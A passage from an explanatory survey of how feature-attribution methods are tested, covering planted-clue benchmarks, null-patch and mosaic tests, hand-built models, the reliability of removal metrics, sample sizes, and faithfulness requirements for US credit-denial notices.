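The input independence rate uses a change that leaves the output almost the same. The software starts with a picture of a dog and adjusts its pixels slightly until adding it to a scene hardly affects any class's logit. In one example, the logits moved by a distance of 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. If δ is this change to the image x, then

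input independence = share of images where |g(x + δ) − g(x)| / g(x) < 10%

An image passes if the region's average goes from 0.20 to 0.21, a 5% change, but fails if it goes to 0.30, a 50% change. Yang and Kim chose a 10% threshold because they could see larger changes on the maps, and they suggest calibrating it with human subjects.

### What BAM found

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the best input dependence rates and also did best on input independence. Yang and Kim report that most of the other methods gave much more credit to the functionless dog in over 80% of the images. Gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply by pixel values, so a conspicuous dog can affect their maps even when it doesn't affect the output.

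The plain gradient did badly on model contrast, however. TCAV scored best, followed by Grad-CAM. TCAV rates a concept such as "dog" for a whole class and doesn't produce a map of pixels. These two methods also tracked small differences in the dog's importance most closely, while guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges no matter how common the dog was.

No single score is enough, because a useless map can do well on any one of them. A map with the same value at every pixel never changes, so it scores 100% on input independence but 0 on model contrast and input dependence.

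### What BAM leaves untested

BAM tests only for false positives, meaning credit given to features that matter less, so a method could miss half of the important scenery and still pass.

Dropping the negative values can also produce false alarms. Suppose one part of the added dog raises the score by 3 and another part lowers it by 3. The dog has no overall effect, but a map of positive values shows only the first part. Under the input independence rate, a map also fails if the region's credit falls by more than 10%, so a failure doesn't always mean that the map highlighted the dog.

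Rescaling causes a different problem for model contrast. If the dog gets 2 units of credit from both classifiers, but the largest value on the map is 4 for one and 10 for the other, dividing each map by its largest value gives the dog 0.5 and 0.2. The contrast is then 0.3 instead of 0.

For the first two scores, the classifiers were trained on images with pasted objects, so the test images resemble their training images. For the third, the classifier was trained on scenes without objects, so its training images didn't include the dog. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one, but they don't guarantee that a method that passes will work on natural photographs. Their argument is plausible, although a pasted object has unusually sharp edges.

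### Forcing a model to use a feature

A planted clue is useful for testing only if the model relies on it. A classifier trained on bamboo forests that all contain a dog could still recognise the forest by the bamboo. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to BAM in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. Yang and Kim's accuracy checks show that their classifiers did respond to the dog, but the data didn't make this necessary. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in another dataset, which showed dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. Its creators had assumed that the model used only the background, but a model trained on it was accurate with the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, or both.

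Their solution is to make the other evidence unreliable. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, a model that ignores the watermark can only guess the label. The probability of guessing at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so accuracy that high shows that the model uses the watermark.

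The score is the share of the total attribution, in absolute value, that falls on the region where the watermark can appear. Zhou and colleagues include this region even for images without a watermark, because the watermark's absence is also evidence.

One study trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to tell apart similar bird species in images altered with watermarks, blurring, noise, or changes in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all the credit should have gone to the altered region. No attribution method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the credit on regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

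The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, but people need attributions most for clues they can't easily see.

When r is above 0.5, the birds themselves carry some information, so the watermark should no longer get all the credit. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the model's accuracy between the birds and the watermark. For a nearly perfect classifier, the watermark's share should be at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r is 0.8. The credit SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but the credit it gave to other alterations didn't follow this trend. This mismatch is weaker evidence against SHAP, because SHAP divides the model's score for one image, while the formula divides its accuracy over many images.

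Even at r = 0.5, a correct attribution may give the bird some credit. Suppose the watermark moves the logit by 10 and the bird's plumage moves it by 1. The watermark decides every label, so accuracy is perfect, but attributions divide the score, which the plumage still affects. This makes 100% a slightly strict target, but it probably explains only part of the gap between 69% and 100%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, the numbers a text model uses to combine information from different words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the model must have used these words to reach its accuracy of over 97%. The words made up 7.9% of the text and received 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs.

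In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When the informative articles were in the second half, they got 12.0% of the attention, while the uninformative ones in the first half got 12.6%. However, this model mixes information between neighbouring words before it computes attention, so attention to a noun might pass on information about the article in front of it.

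### Inputs that cannot affect the output

Another approach is to build an input where part of it has no effect. Many researchers put four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measure how much of the positive credit for a class falls in its own cell:

localisation = positive credit in the correct cell / positive credit in all cells

Attribution spread evenly over the grid scores ¼. But the network processes the whole grid, so a dog in one corner can raise the network's output for a different breed shown in another. A method that credits the first dog may then be correct, even though the test counts this as an error.

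*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) removes this possibility with a design called DiFull, which passes each photograph through the network separately and gives each cell its own output. The other cells can't affect that output, so any credit they receive is wrong. Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight everything typical of the class. They generated 2,000 attributions per method on VGG11 and ResNet18 networks.

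Grad-CAM, one of the best methods in BAM, credited both corners. It gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, so a second photograph that activates the same maps also gets credit.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients were nearly perfect on this test, which is easy for them because the slope is zero wherever an input has no connection to the output. On ordinary grids, their positive credit was almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it.

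The comparison also depends on the layer at which each method is applied. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of the network, while gradient methods explain all of it. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods at the same late layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM on ordinary grids. Blurring the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients also helped, and on VGG11 the blurred maps beat Grad-CAM. Blurring has little downside in this test because the score adds up the credit in each whole cell. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check where the credit should fall within a cell.

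In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) generate inputs from the network without changing it. They start with an image of random noise and optimise one patch to activate class A. They then optimise a second patch, called the null patch, to activate class B without changing the score for class A, whether or not the first patch is present. An explanation of class A should give the null patch no credit.

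In another test, a single patch activates class A but has no effect on class B, so the maps for the two classes should differ. The table gives average results, most from tests on 1,000 generated images per setup. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Credit to the null patch | Similarity of the maps for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 0.047 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.050 |
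| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 |

DeepSHAP approximates SHAP with DeepLIFT's backward pass. Extremal perturbations searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. It rarely assigned importance to the null patch, but when there was only one patch, it highlighted that patch for both classes.

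A third test uses two patches that can each produce the same output alone, so they should share the credit. Guided backpropagation scored highest, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against reading this as a success, because the method also credited null patches and may credit everything.

They checked their patches by removing them and measuring the scores that should have stayed the same. These still changed by about 7%, so the patches were only approximately null. Even an exactly null patch doesn't always deserve zero credit from integrated gradients. Take

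f(a, n) = a + a·n·(1 − n)

at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Switching n between 0 and 1 never changes the output, whether a is 0 or 1. On the straight line between the baseline and the input, however, n takes values in between and does affect the output. Integrated gradients gives n an attribution of −1/6, while its Shapley value is 0. Khakzar and colleagues treat credit for a null patch as a broken rule, but integrated gradients guarantees zero only for features that never affect the function.

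### Text mosaics

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, apply the grid idea to text. They join two or four sentences into a "mosaic", half from the class to be explained and half from other classes. Positive credit should fall on sentences from the target class and negative credit on the rest. After dividing each sentence's attributions by its length, they compute

TextFocus = credit with the correct sign / all credit, both in absolute value

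The printed formulas leave the negative credits negative, but the score is a proportion only if you take their absolute values. Suppose the target sentence gets +0.6 and −0.1, and the other sentence gets +0.1 and −0.2. The correct credit is 0.6 + 0.2 and the absolute values sum to 1.0, so the score is 0.8. Random attributions score about 0.5.

The models were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews and the emotions in tweets. The table shows the average scores.

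| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the input. For methods designed to be complete, Mariotti and colleagues increased the number of steps or samples until the completeness error was below 1%. Gradient SHAP's attributions therefore added up to nearly the correct total, but they located the evidence no better than chance.

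To make sure the models could recognise the evidence, Mariotti and colleagues used only sentences that the model classified correctly when shown alone. With integrated gradients, the trained model scored 0.91 and an untrained one scored 0.51. Changing the order of the sentences made no significant difference.

Unlike the cells in DiFull, the sentences in a mosaic can still affect one another. A positive review may also contain criticism, and giving that criticism negative credit is correct but counts as an error. Both problems would lower the score of a perfect method, but they don't easily explain why four methods scored at chance while two others did well on the same mosaics.

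### Hand-built models

Experimenters can also set a network's weights by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this for a collection of small networks, each with one kind of behaviour, such as an interaction between two features. Each network computes its function exactly, so it can't have learned to use another clue during training. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

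Every method was almost exactly right on a weighted sum. The table shows the mean squared error for two harder behaviours: conflicts, where one feature cancels another, and interactions, where one feature changes the weight of another.

| Method | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
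| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

The gradient methods did much worse on conflicts in the hand-built network than in the trained one. Lee and colleagues explain that a conflict in their network pushes the internal gradients to zero, so neither feature gets any credit. They suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many units, which makes this less likely. Results from a hand-built network can therefore depend on how its designer wired it.

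The "correct" attributions also depend partly on the order in which features are reset. Suppose a score is x·(1 − c), with x = 6 and c = 1, so c cancels x and the score is 0. Lee and colleagues reset c to zero first, which raises the score to 6, and then reset x. This gives −6 to c and 6 to x. For interactions, they reset the features in the opposite order. Using that order here would give both features 0, and the gradient methods would be exactly right.

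Shapley values average the two orders and give −3 and 3, so they count as wrong whichever order the test uses. This is the problem of how to divide a product, which the first section described.

The tests are more reliable when a feature has no effect at all. In one hand-built classifier, some features raise every class's logit equally and so never change the probabilities. DeepLIFT should assign these features zero attribution, but its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. Correcting this reduced the error to 0.

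One study trained image networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds that carried no information. The attributions placed about 95% of the credit on the shape in a convolutional network, compared with about 70% in a vision transformer. The study suggests that the transformer attends more freely to the whole image. The test can't show whether the transformer used the background or the attributions were wrong.

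Researchers can also build transformers by hand. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The paper cautions that results on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones, which are more complex. An explanation method might depend on a property of trained models that compiled models lack.

### Planted clues in language models

Lee and colleagues also planted a clue in a language model by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and to respond normally otherwise. A second version responds to the word more reliably, but its accuracy on school maths problems is 8%, compared with about 50% for the original model. The table shows roughly what share of the positive credit went to the trigger word.

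| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Both versions gave the planted response in every test with the trigger word, but occlusion gave that word only 8% of the credit in the first version. Removing other parts of the prompt must therefore have lowered the score by more in total than removing the trigger did. So a low share for the trigger in that version is poor evidence against a method. The more reliable version is a clearer test, but it is less like an ordinary language model.

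*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on 2,000 paragraphs, each joining part of a story to a science passage that answers a question, such as where photosynthesis takes place. Each method explains the first word of the model's answer, and its score is the credit it gives the relevant words in the science passage minus the credit it gives the story. The paper's own method, HETA, combines attention, the curvature of the model's output and the effect of masking each word. It scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four language models, ahead of ReAgent at 3.35 to 3.78. Integrated gradients scored below zero on all four.

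These numbers are hard to interpret. HETA's attributions are never negative, and the formula scales them to add up to 1, so its score can't exceed 1. The published scores must be on some other scale. Two other language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, chose the relevant words and largely agreed, but their agreement doesn't show which words the tested models used. A tested model may also know that photosynthesis takes place in leaves without reading the passage.

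*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) looks inside the model to check whether it uses a planted clue. The researchers added actors' names to film reviews so that the names predicted the rating. They then intervened on the model's internal parts and found attention heads in later layers that responded to the names and changed the prediction, which is direct evidence that the model used the clue. They built a new attribution method from those heads, and it separated the planted names from other words better than existing methods did. The comparison favored the new method, because they had designed it by studying how the model processed the same kind of clue.

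## Do the tests give consistent results?

Researchers can plant important inputs only in data or a model built for the purpose. On an ordinary model, they have to use removal tests and correlations to compare attribution methods. They need to know whether a different method would have come out best with other images, another replacement colour or another test of the same property.

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it should. A valid test has to be reliable, because a score that varies by chance can't measure a fixed property of an attribution. But consistent results don't make a test valid. For example, scoring heatmaps by the amount of red ink needed to print them would give the same scores every time, but those scores would have nothing to do with the model.

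*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) uses three checks from psychological testing to assess the reliability of tests for feature attributions. It does not check their validity directly because that would require knowing the true attributions.

### An edge detector in first place

Their network classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy. They explained its outputs on all 10,000 test images with four methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP that assigns only positive scores. They also included an edge detector, which ignores the network and should therefore do badly.

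They scored the maps with AOPC in both removal orders, replacing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. They also computed faithfulness correlation one pixel at a time, using 100 random pixels. Each test ran once with the dataset's average colour as the replacement and once with random colours.

When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input scored best with the average colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP scored best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the ranking nearly reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, and gradient times input came last.

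Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, an edge detector gives little credit to large plain areas such as sky, and painting over sky in an average colour removes little information. Second, gradient times input and DeepSHAP rank the most negative pixels last, so the test removes them first. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against the class could barely raise the score. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, both methods beat a random order.

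### Agreement between images

The first check treats each image as a judge who ranks the attribution methods, and measures how well the judges agree. Krippendorff's alpha is

α = 1 − Do/De

where Do is the observed disagreement between the rankings and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random rankings give about 0.

A high alpha requires very consistent results. With only two methods and many images, the formula reduces to (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which one method wins. A method that wins on 80% of the images therefore gives an alpha of only 0.36. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and in this simple case one method must win on about 90% of the images to reach that threshold.

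The table shows alpha for the CIFAR-10 network, with AOPC measured after 100 pixels.

| Test | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

None of the values comes close to 0.65. AOPC was even less consistent when fewer pixels were removed. Its alpha fell from 0.48 with 100 pixels to 0.29 with 20. Including the edge detector raised alpha in several cases because it had the same rank on most images. Alpha therefore depends on which methods are compared, and adding an obviously bad one can make a test look more reliable.

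Alpha may be low because the test is noisy, or because one method really is more faithful on some images and less faithful on others. This experiment can't tell us which. Either way, the average ranking is a poor guide to which method will score best on the next image.

### Agreement between methods and between tests

The second check measures whether the scores of different attribution methods rise and fall together from image to image. Excluding the edge detector, the average correlation between methods was between 0.47 and 0.67 for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first, and between 0.13 and 0.18 for the single-pixel correlation. A high value is weak evidence for a test, because the model's score for some images drops easily whichever pixels are removed, and that alone would raise every method's AOPC on those images.

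The third check compares the tests with one another. For each attribution method, Tomsett and colleagues correlated the scores from two tests across the images. Between the single-pixel correlation test and AOPC with the most relevant pixels replaced first, the correlation ranged from 0.00 (for DeepSHAP) to 0.34 (for the plain gradient). Even two versions of AOPC that differed only in the replacement colour had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77.

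The AOPC scores from the two removal orders had correlations between 0.11 and 0.77, which suggests that the two tests disagree. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are, so tests that agreed would have a negative correlation. Easily damaged images are a likely explanation here too.

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found the opposite. It compared more than a dozen attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between the two orders and suggest running only one to save computing time. They measured logits, whereas Tomsett and colleagues measured probabilities, and they used different networks, so it is unclear why the results differ. It is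 therefore safer to check that the two orders agree on a given model before dropping one.

Both studies correlate scores across images, which doesn't show whether the same method would score best in two tests. Suppose method A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three images in one test and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in another, and method B scores 0.6 less each time. For each method the correlation between the tests is −1, but A scores higher than B on every image in both tests.

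On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between deletion scores with three kinds of replacement. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods by deletion changed sharply with the replacement. Both results can hold because a new replacement can shift all of one method's scores up or down without changing which images score highest.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared how different tests rank attribution methods in *DocXEval*. They applied 13 methods and 17 tests to four models on eight datasets, with tasks that included classifying documents, labelling the words on forms and receipts, and answering questions about a page. AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation ranked the methods in much the same order. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with the other faithfulness tests, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity did not correlate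 with them, and neither did monotonicity, which checks whether the output moves steadily in one direction as features change in order of credit.

This is more agreement than Tomsett and colleagues found, partly because averaging over many documents removes much of the noise from individual ones. The tests that replace features may also agree because they all used the same groups of features and the same baselines, so an unrealistic baseline could push several rankings in the same direction.

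### What can a low correlation mean?

The simplest explanation is noise. If chance accounts for half the variance in each of two tests, their scores will correlate at only about 0.5 even when both measure the same thing. Gevaert and colleagues estimated the noise in sensitivity-n by repeating it 100 times on the same images. On large photographs, the random choice of pixel sets caused much of the variation in the scores. Removing sets of image regions instead of pixels gave a much clearer signal, because a hundred random draws cover the possible sets of regions better than the possible sets of pixels. Repeating a test this way separates noise from real differences between images, which alpha can't do.

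A test can also fail to distinguish the methods. Saifullah and colleagues examined the two tests that had no correlation with the rest and judged both unsuitable for their setting. Monotonicity returns only 0 or 1, and it was usually 0 because one small reversal anywhere in the curve gives a 0. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to every method except the two based on attention.

For infidelity, that verdict covers only one choice of perturbation. The test replaced the input with a noisy baseline, which mostly checks whether the attributions add up to the right total. Such a check can't distinguish one complete attribution from another. The test also used raw features, while the other faithfulness tests used whole words and image patches. Measuring infidelity by removing patches might have separated the methods.

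Finally, two tests may measure different things. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) gives an example. Some researchers have replaced the straight line of integrated gradients with a curved path through images from a generative model, hoping to avoid unrealistic inputs. Kavak and Wachinger compared curved and straight paths with the same baselines, so the attributions have the same total and can differ only in how it is divided among the inputs. The table shows the results for one generator and a vision transformer, on about 1,480 photographs of cats and dogs. The last column gives the winner if the difference was statistically significant.

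| Test | Good value | Straight | Curved | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | High | 0.656 | 0.665 | Curved |
| Faithfulness correlation | High | 0.115 | 0.126 | Curved |
| Monotonicity correlation | High | 0.219 | 0.252 | Curved |
| Deletion | Low | 0.257 | 0.260 | – |
| Faithfulness estimate | High | 0.505 | 0.502 | – |
| Top pixel falls on the animal | High | 0.728 | 0.721 | – |
| Top 1,000 pixels fall on the animal | High | 0.682 | 0.674 | Straight |
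| Top pixels fill the animal's outline | High | 0.569 | 0.564 | Straight |
| Similarity to the map for another class | Low | 0.524 | 0.552 | Straight |

(Monotonicity correlation and the faithfulness estimate both compare credit with the model's response as groups of pixels are replaced, the former by rank and the latter by amount.)

A researcher could make either path look better by reporting only three of these tests. But the results follow a pattern. The three tests on which the straight path does better measure where the credit falls or whether it changes with the class. On the five that compare the attributions with the model's output, the curved path either does better or shows no detectable difference.

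The same pattern partly repeats in another experiment, which used three datasets and two networks. In all six combinations, the curved path scored better on monotonicity correlation and the straight path scored better on the similarity test. Noise is very unlikely to produce that result, but a consistent bias in one of the tests could, and the experiment can't show which test better reflects what the networks did.

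Across all 48 comparisons with this generator, the straight path did better in 10, the curved path did better in 13, and 25 showed no significant difference. With a second generator, the straight path did better in 33 and worse in 3. These counts fit Kavak and Wachinger's conclusion that curved paths bring no consistent gain.

### Do results carry over to other data?

Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it is based on. DeepSHAP has stronger theoretical support because it approximates Shapley values, but it needs far more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images in most tests. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of the images in almost every test.

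A method's ranking on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank on a hospital's X-rays. The reversal could be due to the data, the network or both, because the study used a small network for MNIST and larger ones for the photographs.

Even the result of a pass-or-fail check can depend on the dataset. One common check randomises the model's weights and requires the attributions to change, since attributions that stay the same can't depend on what the model learned. XRAI, a version of integrated gradients that assigns attributions to whole image regions, had passed this check on MNIST. Gevaert and colleagues confirmed that result but found that XRAI failed on other datasets.

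Gevaert and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the disagreement between tests comes from the type of map a method produces. On the more complex images, methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, did well on different tests from methods that produce fine-grained maps, such as DeepLIFT. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that the two types require different tests, but say this needs further research.

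### Consistent tests that can still be wrong

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applied the same reliability checks to grid tests, using mosaics of two photographs from the target class and two from other classes. For the share of positive credit that fell on the target class, alpha with a ResNet50 network was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all of ImageNet. With VGG11, an older network, alpha stayed below 0.6.

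These values are much higher than those for removal tests, but they don't make the mosaic test valid. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect score by giving all its credit to a single pixel, which would be useless as an explanation. Part of the consistency may also come from B-cos, which did well throughout. B-cos requires a specially built network, so it wasn't explaining the same model as the other methods.

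Each mosaic test was fairly consistent with itself, but different tests produced different rankings. B-cos did very well on a test that measures what share of positive credit falls in the right place, but very badly on one that also counts negative credit, because it assigns almost no negative credit.

The most consistent test of accuracy in the study by Gevaert and colleagues has a similar weakness. It adds a patch designed to change the model's prediction and checks whether the top-ranked pixels cover the patch. Such patches have sharp contrasts, so a method that highlights sharp contrasts anywhere would probably do well without describing the model. Gevaert and colleagues recommend choosing tests by running a pilot on a small number of images (64 in their example) and keeping the tests that have a high alpha and low correlations with one another. This avoids noisy and duplicate tests,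 but it could easily select a test that consistently measures the wrong thing.

### How many images does a comparison need?

The number depends on the size of the difference relative to its variation between images. Let d be the average difference between two methods' scores on the same image, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

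n = (2.8/d)² images.

In the comparison of curved and straight paths, d was 0.128 for insertion, so about 480 images would be enough for a single test. Kavak and Wachinger corrected for 96 comparisons, and the strictest correction of that kind would raise the number to about 1,100. With the 256 images that Gevaert and colleagues used, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is at least 0.175.

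The correction matters because 48 tests at the 5% level produce two or three false positives on average when there are no real differences. With a ResNet-50 network on the same pet photographs, the straight path had the better insertion score by 0.003, a difference that was barely significant before the correction and not significant after it. The transformer's significant difference was in the opposite direction.

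A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two methods are equally good. In the test of whether the top pixel falls on the animal, the straight path led by 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 2.9. A real advantage of two points for the straight path would fit these data. To claim equivalence, a tester has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be negligible and show that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions.

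A statistically significant difference is also a poor guide to which method will score better on a single image. If the per-image differences in insertion score follow a bell curve, a d of 0.128 means that the curved path scored better on about 55% of the photographs. That is significant with 1,480 photographs, but the alpha for the two paths would be about 0.01. Such a small advantage could help a developer choosing one method for a million images, but not a clinician looking at one scan, because the other method would score better almost half the time.

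Researchers who publish a new test can make these problems easier to spot. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form that lists a test's stability, its correlation with related tests, its known failures, and ways an explanation can score well without being better. Sarpong and Commey ask users to run several tests and report where the results disagree.

Averaging over more images makes a score more precise but doesn't correct bias. The edge detector outscored methods that examine the network, and those scores came from 10,000 images, with confidence intervals so narrow that they barely showed on the graph.

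## Which test suits which use?

Some tests would rank attributions differently even if they had no noise or bias. Shanklin and colleagues prove this by comparing three attributions for a score that depends on four features. Every number in the example is exact, yet infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first.

### One score, three winners

The score is 20 when all four features are present. These are the other values that the tests need:

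| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |

Removing a feature never raises the score, so the example doesn't depend on an erratic model.

Here, the infidelity test removes one feature at random and compares the drop in score with that feature's attribution. The four drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions.

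| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For B, the errors on the single removals are 10, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares average 25.5. Keeping only features 2 and 3 lowers the original score by 13, to 7, and removing them lowers it by 15, to 5.

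A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce a score of only 1. B's top two features preserve the most of the score on their own, and removing C's top two lowers the score the most. Infidelity therefore ranks A above C, while comprehensiveness ranks C above A. Both rankings are valid because the tests check different claims about the model.

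### What "faithful" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues break a test into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs x′ that the tester compares with the original input x. The assessment gives each comparison a number, which is higher when the model's response supports the explanation. The aggregation rule combines these numbers into one result. The table breaks several tests into these parts, with s for the model's score and signs chosen so that higher is always better.

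| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | −(predicted drop − observed drop)² | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of n features removed | Observed drop, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top k features removed | s(x) − s(x′) | Average |
| AOPC | Top features removed, for each k from 0 to L | s(x) − s(x′) | Average |
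| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Noise added to the top features | Size of s(x) − s(x′), ignoring its sign | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the top k features kept | s(x′) − s(x) | Average |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use a single comparison, so the average is just that value. AOPC scores each comparison the same way as comprehensiveness and differs only in which comparisons it makes. PGI measures the size of the change in the score and ignores its direction. If altering a top-ranked feature raises the score by 0.3, PGI counts that as +0.3, while a drop-based test would count it as −0.3. PGI therefore suits a developer who wants to find every influential feature. The sign matters to a lender explaining a refusal, who needs the factors that pushed towards refusal.

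These choices are open because people can read an attribution such as (12, 3, 2, 1) as a prediction of four drops in the model's output, as a ranking, or as a selection of the top two features. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" only requires the explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour. What an explanation means depends on how people use it.

Their framework partly builds in this conclusion, since it admits only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and the view that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the model's internal computation. People who hold that view define faithfulness differently, so choosing different comparisons wouldn't settle the disagreement.

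### What US lenders have to disclose

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to adverse action notices, the letters in which US lenders give their principal reasons for refusing credit. Congress introduced the requirement in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. The notices should also help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. If the stated reason is false, the notice neither discourages discrimination nor helps the applicant.

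The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives its official interpretation of the rule in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The rule sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

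Lenders can choose how they select reasons. The interpretation describes two acceptable methods, which both name the factors where the applicant's score falls furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Both methods need a separate score for each factor, as on a traditional scorecard, and a model may not have separate scores when factors interact.

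These requirements are still in force after recent changes in federal policy. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on adverse action notices, including one about complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The withdrawal didn't change the rule or its official interpretation. A revision that took effect in July 2026 removed the "effects test", which had covered policies with discriminatory effects. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists two other changes, neither of which concerns the notices.

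In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), guidance for its examiners on banks' use of AI. The title is the current administration's name for AI. The guidance covers credit decisions but sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The advocacy group Better Markets objected that it does not address AI systems that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

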